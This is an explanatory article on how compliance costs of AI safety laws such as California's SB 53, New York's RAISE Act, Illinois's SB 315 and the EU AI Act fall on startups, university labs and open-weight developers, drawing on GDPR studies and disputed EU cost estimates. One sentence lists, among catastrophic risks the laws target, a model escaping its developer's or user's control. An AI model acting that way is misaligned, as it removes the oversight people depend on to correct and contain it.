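# How the costs of AI safety rules fall on startups, academic labs and open-weight developers

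## Who builds AI models and what safety rules ask of them

AI safety rules are laws that require AI developers to look for and reduce serious dangers in their systems, and to tell the public or a government office what they have done. China, the European Union and three American states adopted such rules between 2023 and 2026. Complying takes staff, computing time and legal advice. A company with billions in revenue may hardly notice the expense, but a startup of twenty people, a university group or a team that gives its model away may find the same duty hard to meet. A few duties are also poorly suited to models that anyone can download. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how unequal the burden is and what the law should do about it.

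### The developers

The AI models at issue here are essentially very long lists of numbers called weights. Each weight scales a signal passing through a network of simple units, and together the weights determine what the model outputs for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, an automatic process that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs match a large body of text, images or other data well enough. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help.

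Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is a rough proxy for how capable and expensive a model is, and several laws use it to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with a small, specialized data set. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, so a firm that can't afford to train a large model can still adapt one into a tool for radiologists or tax lawyers.

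In May 2026 Sexton counted seven frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Most of the leading American developers sell access to closed models. Customers send requests to a service and never hold the weights, so the developer can monitor how people use the model, block an account or withdraw the model. DeepSeek, in China, and Mistral, in France, are large developers that publish weights. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

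Open-weight developers can be large or small. EleutherAI, for example, is a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers. Some startups train their own models from scratch, open or closed, and must raise money for compute before they have much to sell. Far more startups build on other firms' models, either by paying for access or by fine-tuning downloaded weights. They are customers of the large developers and sometimes compete with them. University labs mostly study existing models and train small ones. They rely on grants and seldom have compliance staff.

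### The main laws

Five laws come up again and again in the argument over costs:

- The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, covers both AI products and the general-purpose models beneath them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".
- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026 and was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
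- New York's RAISE Act, whose final version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, starts on January 1, 2027, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports.
- Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026 and adds a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the main step beyond the other two states.
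- China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public and require some providers to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

The three state laws share much of their wording, and each has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above a set threshold. Most of the work falls on large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. KPMG judges in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that only a few companies and models may meet the thresholds so far, though the number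 could rise quickly by 2030.

Startups that build on other firms' models are mostly outside these state laws. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power on a model. On a plain reading, a startup that adds a little fine-tuning to someone else's model does not qualify. The EU places light transparency duties on fine-tuners. The European Commission, assessing its own rules, says in its *General FAQ* that they let the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burden.

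### The recurring duties and the work behind them

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that AI companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures appeared in all nine: developers must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and mitigate the risks they find. Security measures appeared in every framework except Anthropic's. Incident reporting is common, but outside audits are rare.

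A safety framework sets out how a company will handle catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics it must cover, including the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the company will release a model. A law firm can draft some of this, but deciding where a dangerous capability begins takes people who understand both the model and a field such as virology. The company must also follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

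The main technical requirement is risk assessment. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. To test for these risks, a developer needs specialists to write the test problems, engineers to draw out the model's full capabilities, and computing time to run the trials. Developers must repeat much of this work for each new model. Large developers in all three states must also send officials, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. The EU's code also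 covers societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, so a company selling there has more to test.

Mitigation means putting safeguards in place. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, or limit who gets access. Filters and account monitoring are part of the service around the model, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them.

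The security requirements in these laws are mainly meant to stop thieves and disloyal employees from copying or altering a model's weights. Developers need access controls, hardened computers and staff to monitor them. SB 53 applies this duty to "unreleased" weights, so an open-weight developer no longer has to secure a model's weights once it publishes them.

Incident reporting requires a company to notice that something has gone wrong, decide whether it meets the legal definition, and report it to the right office on time. California allows 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. All three states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The report can be short, and the expense comes from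 keeping someone on call, including on weekends, who can investigate. In the three states, this duty also applies to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

Outside audit is the least settled duty. According to CSIS, legislators added an outside review to both RAISE and SB 53 but removed it before the bills were finalized. Illinois kept the requirement, for large developers only, from 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, indicates how much work an audit involves. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must have worked with experts in frontier-model safety, and must see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The audit report covers compliance, internal controls and the seniority of the people in charge, and the developer then publishes a redacted copy.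 Auditors also take on legal obligations, which CSIS warns could discourage evaluators, many of them independent researchers, from entering a field that is still small.

The rules also impose smaller costs. Developers generally keep compliance records for the life of the model plus five years (ten years in the EU), and California and Illinois require an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers. New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering their laws.

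AI safety laws add less to the biggest companies' expenses than the full cost of compliance. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so their new expense is only for what the statute requires beyond what they already did. A new company that crosses the thresholds without a safety team has to build everything the law requires from scratch.

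### Frontier rules and product rules

Everything in the list above concerns the model and the firm that trains it. Other rules concern what a product does, regardless of who trained the model inside it. The EU AI Act contains both kinds. Its "high-risk" rules apply to systems for purposes such as analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The maker of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

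The model rules in the same act have a different timetable. Since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

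American state laws similarly divide between rules for frontier models and rules for AI products. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with issues such as bias and discrimination. A startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model to rank job applicants may have no obligations under SB 53 but many under a product rule, while a laboratory that trains a frontier model and sells no hiring software is in the opposite position.

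People often use cost figures for one family of rules to argue against the other. The confusion can start with a complaint like the one in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), in which the trade association ACT reports its members' concern that the high-risk obligations were disproportionate for small companies. That concern may well be justified, but it is about product rules. The cost of documenting a CV screener is very little help in estimating the cost of testing whether a frontier model can help with bioweapons, and the two costs fall mostly on different firms.

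### Legal duty and incidence

A law specifies who must act, but others may bear some of the cost. Economists call the way a cost is finally divided its incidence. The usual example is a payroll tax, which the employer sends to the government but workers partly bear if their wages grow more slowly as a result.

Safety duties can also raise costs for firms they don't cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $50 million a year on compliance and raises all its prices by half a percent to recover it. A startup that buys $400,000 of model access a year then pays about $2,000 more, even though no safety law applies to it. But the developer might not raise its prices. A cost that doesn't change with sales gives a firm no immediate reason to charge more, and its shareholders may absorb the loss. Customers bear such a cost mainly when it keeps rivals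 out of the market and leaves fewer sellers to choose from.

Developers who give their weights away can't raise prices to cover the cost of following safety rules, so their funders pay it. A university lab, for example, would have to use research grant money. If the developer decides not to publish the weights, users go without the model.

Who bears the cost also depends on how far down the supply chain a law reaches. California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, would have put duties on operators of computing clusters, who rent machines to startups and could have passed the expense on in the rent. CSIS predicts, without offering measurements, that duties on other actors in the chain could disproportionately affect small businesses that integrate models into their own applications. An exemption therefore spares a small firm the paperwork and penalties, but only part of the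 cost.

### A standard objection to safety bills

The burden on small and open developers has become one of the most common arguments against AI safety legislation, and it has influenced the statutes. California's SB 1047 covered some fine-tuned models as well as large original ones, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. In the findings of a later bill, SB 53, the legislature wrote that the law should work "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The act also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for startups and researchers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

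These concessions did not end the dispute. Frazier and Thierer, opponents of state regulation, argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly state rules will derail AI progress. In December 2025 the Trump administration ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. However, the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Their support may mean that the duties are bearable, or that large firms do not mind a rule their future rivals would struggle to meet. But the revenue threshold in the Illinois law spares those rivals most of the duties until they are large themselves.

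In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones SB 1047 singled out, or more so. The same objection applies to every exemption for small developers. California's legislature left the matter open, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

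## Why a fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm

Some of the cost of obeying a safety rule has nothing to do with how much a company sells. A lawyer needs about as long to read a statute for a client with ten customers as for one with ten million, and much the same goes for drafting a safety framework or setting up an anonymous reporting channel. These are fixed costs. Variable costs grow with use: the busier a service is, the more flagged conversations its staff have to check. As a share of revenue, a firm's compliance burden is

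burden = (F + vQ) / R

where F is the fixed compliance cost for the year, v the compliance cost per unit sold, Q the number of units sold and R the revenue.

Two hypothetical firms, startup S and incumbent L, compete in the same market. S has revenue of $3 million a year, and L has $3 billion. Each has fixed compliance costs of $300,000 and spends another one cent on compliance for every dollar of sales.

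| | Startup S | Incumbent L |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3 million | $3 billion |
| Fixed cost | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Variable cost | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Total burden | 11% | 1.01% |

The variable cost is the same 1% for both firms, so the fixed cost accounts for the whole gap. In dollars, though, L pays about 92 times as much as S. People sometimes disagree about which firm a rule burdens more only because they are using different measures.

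A cost that doesn't depend on sales can still recur. If assessing each model's risks cost $300,000 and L had twenty models, L would spend $6 million, which is still only 0.2% of its revenue. The formula doesn't work for a developer with no revenue. A university group that gives its model away has to compare the cost with its budget instead, and $300,000 is 30% of a $1 million grant.

### Entry and prices

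A fixed cost matters most before a firm exists, when its founders are deciding whether to start. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) models a similar decision for mobile apps. A developer estimates an app's revenue, knowing the estimate may be wrong, and builds the app if the estimate exceeds the cost of development. A new rule raises that cost and may also lower the revenue, so projects that were barely worth starting no longer are. If the founders of S expect revenue of $3 million and costs of $2.8 million before compliance, they expect a profit of $200,000. Spending $300,000 on compliance would turn that into a loss of $100,000, so they don't start.

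How much the public loses depends on how well founders can predict success. The rule deters only weak projects if they predict it perfectly, but if nobody can tell in advance, the deterred projects include the same share of future hits as the ones that go ahead. Owners of existing products already know what those products earn and have paid for development, so they keep a product if its remaining revenue justifies the cost of compliance. The products they withdraw are mostly ones that few people used.

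Once S is in business, it would need to raise its prices by 10% to recover the cost from its customers, assuming that none left. L would need to raise its prices by only 0.01%, and may not do so. If customers see the two products as interchangeable, L's price is the most that S can charge. S then has to accept lower profits, hire fewer engineers or ask its investors for more money. It can charge more if it sells something L doesn't, such as a model tuned for radiologists. Variable costs are easier to pass on, since they push up L's price too.

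### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

Suppose L competes with ten startups like S, and a rule with a fixed cost of $300,000 drives five of them out of business. If L picks up half of their combined $15 million in sales and keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, it earns an extra $1.5 million and comes out $1.2 million ahead after paying for its own compliance. But if the rule also costs one cent per dollar of sales, L pays another $30 million, far more than it gained. An incumbent that wanted to profit from its rivals' closing would therefore favor duties that consist mostly of paperwork and oppose duties that grow with use.

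A large company may support a safety bill for reasons other than raising its rivals' costs. It may already do what the bill requires, or it may worry that an accident at a careless competitor would damage the whole industry. The strategy fails if the law exempts the rivals, because L then pays the fixed cost alone and S can undercut it a little more easily than before.

### Compliance work across the American economy

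In the United States, the smallest firms spend the smallest share of their wage bill on complying with regulation. If fixed costs were all that mattered, they would spend the largest share. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used descriptions of 19,636 work tasks to identify those that involve complying with rules. They combined these with government wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance. The average was 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax work. Those figures cover all regulation together, so the 10% that a single rule takes from S in the example is extreme.

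The share rises from about 1.1% in the smallest firms to a peak of about 1.67% in firms with around 500 employees, then declines. The peak is 18% higher than the share in the largest firms. The pattern holds when comparing firms within the same industry and state, and even when comparing the same firm at different sizes. It also appears in 14 million job advertisements, where medium-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small or large ones do for the same occupation.

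Fixed costs explain the decline above 500 employees. Large firms can afford specialists, who do the work more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending nearly triples between firms of 50 and 5,000 employees. The rise below 500 occurs because American law exempts small firms from many duties and adds new ones as they grow. Trebbi and colleagues also tested whether small firms comply less because inspectors overlook them, by separating compliance tasks that respond to new rules from those that respond to changes in regulators' staffing. Tasks that respond to new rules accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and the peak, so uneven enforcement seems to matter little.

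This supports a common reply to the fixed-cost argument, which is that large firms have more duties. Those duties can be very expensive. JPMorgan Chase told shareholders that it would add 13,000 employees to its compliance and control work between 2012 and 2014. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) quotes a law article saying that HSBC spent $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its entire US business. For a bank in that position, the example's assumption of an equal F is plainly wrong.

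But the low figure for small firms doesn't show that a uniform rule would cost them little. They spend little partly because lawmakers have spared them some requirements. The data also leave out two expenses a startup is especially likely to have: the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a system, and the fees of outside lawyers and consultants. Surveys suggest that outside advice makes up only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm without its own lawyer may have to buy nearly all its legal help. A study of existing firms also leaves out those that regulation stopped from opening.

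### Costs and profits under the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a better test of what happens without an exemption. Since May 25, 2018, it has applied to firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU, including firms based elsewhere. It has no minimum size threshold, as the economist Diego Jiménez Hernández notes, and it affected more than 20 million firms.

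The GDPR imposes both kinds of cost. A data protection officer's salary may not depend on how much data the firm holds, while the work of answering customers' requests to see or delete their data grows with the number of customers. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firms paid about 41 times as much, so compliance took a smaller share of a large firm's revenue if that revenue was more than 41 times the smaller firm's. L has a thousand times the revenue of S. These figures are rough because the surveys covered different mixes of firms and their averages vary widely.

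Demirer and colleagues based their own estimates, revised in February 2026, on a large cloud-computing provider's records for 2015 to 2021 rather than on a survey. They compared companies operating only in the EU with similar companies operating only in the United States, about 37,000 in total. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored about 26% less data than the American ones and used about 15% less computing. The economists used changes in firms' mix of data and computing to estimate how much the law had in effect raised the price of holding data. The increase averaged 22.4%, but it was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth.

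This estimate covers only variable costs. In the example, S and L had the same v, but under the GDPR the small firm's v seems to have risen about twice as much as the large firm's. One likely reason is that larger firms have better resources for compliance, such as software that handles deletion requests automatically.

The effect on total costs was much smaller. Data made up only 23% of what firms spent on data and computing combined, and that combined spending was a modest part of their budgets. The GDPR raised variable production costs by an estimated 0.62% in software, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. At the software average, a firm with production costs of $3 million would pay about $18,600 more a year, which is unlikely to make it close. But these estimates exclude fixed costs such as the data protection officer. The sample also consists of steady cloud customers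 that were in business well before the law took effect, so it can't show how the GDPR affected new firms.

Profits are a more direct measure of whether firms could pass the cost on. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared companies with more and less exposure to EU markets, before and after 2018. They found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not fall, as one would expect if the firms absorbed the cost. The working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), had reported much larger effects, with profits falling by 8% across all exposed firms and by almost double that at small technology companies, but changing little at large ones. This contrast between small and large companies fits the theory, but it deserves less weight than the published result because it comes from the version with the higher estimates.

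### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Roughly a third of all apps disappeared within three quarters. Those apps had accounted for only 3.3% of usage, as one would expect if developers were dropping products that weren't worth fixing.

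The greater loss was in new apps, whose entry fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%. Developers evidently had little or no ability to predict which apps would succeed, so the law prevented popular apps as well as useless ones. Using a model of consumer demand, the economists estimate that in the long run app users would lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

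The GDPR very probably caused much of this change, but the exact amount is uncertain because the law affected developers nearly everywhere, leaving the study no untreated group for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of how far the law reached. The exits could also reflect something else happening worldwide, such as Google's own removal of apps that broke its rules, but Google's main crackdowns came well before or well after May 2018. Two other findings also point to the GDPR. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none, and entry fell by about half in Apple's store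 too.

Even then, compliance costs can explain only part of it. The GDPR also restricted targeted advertising, which many free apps depend on, so it reduced revenue as well as raising costs. In the economists' 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, about 48% mentioned additional costs, and 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already finished. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it can't show directly how many small firms gave up.

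Johnson (2024), reviewing the economics of the GDPR, similarly concludes that it reduced venture funding for technology firms, sped up market exit and slowed entry.

### Did the largest firms gain?

The closest evidence on raising rivals' costs comes from the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar tools. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) suggests two ways a privacy law could favor the largest suppliers. They have more resources for compliance, and websites that must cut back on suppliers may keep the one with the better product, often a larger supplier.

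The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, covers more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these sites used 15% fewer outside suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the top suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and the relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook grew. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall rise had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

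The total number of supplier relationships fell by 15%, so a company's share had to rise by nearly 18% just to keep the same number of websites. The study therefore shows that the GDPR hurt the giants less than their competitors, at least for some months. It doesn't show that Google or Facebook made money from the law, or that they wanted it.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. For L, 4% is $120 million. For S, the maximum of €20 million is more than six times its annual revenue, so the small firm faces a larger maximum fine relative to its revenue. In practice, regulators do fine small firms, but they have imposed the largest fines on companies that can pay them. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 public fines worth just over €3 billion in total. Meta's €1.2 billion and Amazon's €746 million make up well over half of that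 sum, while a quarter of the fines were under €2,000 and fell on small businesses.

### Can rules help an unknown firm?

A hospital choosing between a model from L and one from S can't easily check whether either is safe, and only L has a reputation that reassures buyers. If both firms must meet the same legal standard, the hospital has less reason to insist on the better-known one. In theory, regulation could therefore bring S enough new business to more than cover its fixed compliance cost.

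Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more broadly that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that unclear liability paralyzes companies, and that investment flows toward regulated markets. He also cites a 2017 review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on firms' competitiveness. None of this measures whether buyers trust an unknown company more once a law covers it, and websites kept the biggest suppliers after the GDPR, which is discouraging. An outside audit with published results might reassure buyers more, because it gives them specific findings to look at, but it would also be a fixed cost.

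### From privacy law to frontier AI

The GDPR is a poor guide to laws on frontier models. It covers millions of firms of every size, whereas the three state laws' thresholds for compute and revenue exclude most firms. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, agree that compute is a reasonable proxy for the ability to pay. When experts proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, training a model with that much compute cost roughly $100 million. A fixed compliance cost of $300,000 would add 0.3%. The real cost of frontier safety work may be much higher, and estimates of AI compliance costs vary enormously, but a developer at this scale has far more money than someone who writes free apps in their spare time. The frontier laws also don't take away a developer's main source of income, as the GDPR did for some apps.

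The comparison is more useful for product rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which can apply to a startup with twenty employees and one product that screens job applicants. Its founder faces much the same choice as the app developers did, so the fall in app entry is a reasonable warning, though the percentage will probably differ.

For the frontier laws, the American wage data are a closer parallel. In those data, mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden because exemptions protect the smallest firms and scale protects the largest. The AI equivalent is a developer that has just passed the revenue threshold. It takes on the full set of duties at once, perhaps without a compliance department, while competing with companies many times its size. It may have been tempted to stay below the threshold. It may also have to comply with several states' laws. Trebbi and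 colleagues found that firms operating in more than one state spent a larger share of their wages on compliance than firms of the same size in a single state. Because the state AI laws overlap heavily, complying with a second one should cost less than complying with the first, but a developer still has to track different deadlines and report to different offices.

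## What AI rules cost small firms: the estimates and why they disagree

The $300,000 fixed cost in the example of startup S and incumbent L is invented, but researchers, lobby groups and governments have tried to estimate the real cost. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percent of the cost of building a model to more than twice a startup's research budget. Most of the disagreement comes from pricing different rules or counting different things, though a few of the published totals also contain clear mistakes.

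### Where the 17% comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that the planned EU AI Act would cost about 17% of the value of an AI system each year. The European Commission had hired the team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They priced five duties from a 2020 Commission white paper: checking training data, keeping records, informing users, providing for human oversight, and making the system accurate and robust. All five are product rules, so the figure doesn't apply to frontier laws such as SB 53.

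Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for measuring red tape. It breaks each duty into tasks, such as filling in forms or correcting errors, and multiplies the time each task takes by a wage. For one average system, they counted 343 hours of work a year, which comes to €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €500 for extra data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, for a total of €29,277. According to price guides on the websites of AI development companies, a customized system could cost up to €250,000, and the team used €170,000 as a reference value. The total is 17.2% of that value.

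Renda and colleagues acknowledge that some of these inputs are shaky. Most of the experts at their workshop said that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage for only the 343 hours would raise the figure to almost 24%. The team also left out lawyers and consultants, because hourly fees ranged from €250 to €1,600 and nobody could say how many hours a company would need. Many companies said they would need outside legal advice for all the compliance work, and there was general agreement that this expense would burden small firms most.

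Other assumptions push the figure up. The 17% is for a company starting from nothing, although any competent developer already checks whether its system is accurate. Deducting for existing practice lowers the cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. The deduction is a guess, based on the assumption that IT, the best-prepared industry, could avoid half the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up.

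The 17% estimate can't show whether small firms bear a heavier burden, because Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to a system's value. They treated an advanced system as several €170,000 units, each with the same compliance cost, so a €1.7 million system costs ten times as much to make compliant as a €170,000 one. In the burden formula, the whole cost is variable and F is zero. The calculation also divides a yearly cost by a one-time price. If the full €29,277 recurred every year for five years, the total would be 86% of the system's original price, though the team expected the work to get cheaper with experience.

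### Where the €400,000 comes from

A company selling a high-risk system must also prove that it complies. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two ways to do this. The company can have an outside body examine the system itself, which they estimated at €23,000, or it can set up a quality management system (written procedures, checks and records for developing its products) and have an outside body audit that.

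The numbers for the second route come from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a company of 100 employees launching a single medical device. If it had no quality system, it would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 on setting one up, protecting its information, paying for audits and documenting its first product. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one full-time employee, bringing the first-year total to between €264,400 and €401,450. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

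The €400,000 figure is therefore the top of the range for the first-year cost to a company with no quality system. A company that already has one would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it, plus upkeep. A second product would add only €13,000 to €37,500 for documents and their review.

To cover smaller firms, Renda and colleagues assumed that about half of the set-up cost was the same for everyone and the other half grew with the number of staff. They treated upkeep as entirely fixed. They worked out the result for a firm of 50, and the same formula gives a figure for a firm of ten:

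| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

On these assumptions, the smallest firm pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest. This probably overstates the gap, because a startup of ten is unlikely to hire an eleventh person just to maintain its quality system and might instead pay a consultant for a few days a month. But the table also leaves out legal fees and the sales a company loses while it waits for its certificate.

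### From one system to a whole economy

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used the study to argue against the draft law. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry think tank. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

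CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a response from the study's team, has as its main objection that the €31 billion treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk. The arithmetic supports this. The study's higher forecast of European AI spending for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. But the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. At 10%, the study's assumption, the total falls to €3.1 billion, and a deduction for existing practice lowers it to €2.4 billion. CEPS also faulted the center for counting whole sectors as high-risk when the law lists particular uses. In education, for example, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets access to a school, but not other classroom software.

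CEPS was right about the total, but its reply makes the law look a little cheaper than its study did. The €2.4 billion excludes certification. With certification, the study's figures for the same five years add up to €4.4 billion. CEPS also said that the €400,000 was not its number and that the center had probably added a one-off cost to a yearly one, but the study adds the same costs and gives the result. Mueller's error was to present the most expensive case as the cost for a "typical" small or mid-sized enterprise.

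The Commission left the cost of quality management systems out of its own assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system. That may be true of medical device makers, but it is doubtful for startups, since Renda and colleagues found small firms less likely to have one. They also warned that the initial expense might deter newcomers.

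In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticized both sides, noting that the Commission had dropped some of the study's cost categories and that the center had failed to notice. Both broadly support the law, and Haataja runs Saidot, an AI governance company. Their later article, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022), raised a difficulty for any estimate, because the draft asked for data sets "free of bias", which they called implausible. An analyst can estimate the cost of documenting a reasonable effort to find bias, but removing every bias may be impossible however much a firm spends. They also wanted the Commission to clarify what the law would require of a startup that grows from 4 million to 40 million users without changing its product's purpose.

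People were still citing these figures in 2026, after the dispute over them. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeat both the 17% and the €400,000 as estimates for the AI Act, though they present each as a maximum. In March 2026 Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade group DIGITALEUROPE, published an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

### One firm, two methods

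The choice of method alone can change the estimate for a single company more than tenfold. *The AI Act*, a paper by the consultants Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, modeled an AI provider with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. They first applied the 2021 study's method, which in effect treats the firm's revenue as about 136 systems worth €170,000 each. The estimated cost was €3.98 million, and the work would have occupied 71 full-time staff, nearly half the company.

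An itemised list of what the firm would have to do and buy came to €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, with fewer than three full-time staff. Support from publicly backed innovation hubs reduced the cost to €229,444. These lower figures are more believable because a company's revenue includes customer service, consulting and sometimes hardware, none of which needs a separate compliance file, and one set of tools and procedures can serve many products.

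Pellegrino and colleagues also found faults in the study that could make its estimate too low. The €170,000 is what a customer pays for an AI application, which can be far less than the developer spent to build it. The study also predates the Commission's draft law, so it left out the cost of the risk management system that the draft required. The consultants left this out too, to keep their results comparable, so even the €301,200 figure excludes the cost of one of the law's main duties.

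### A startup's own bills

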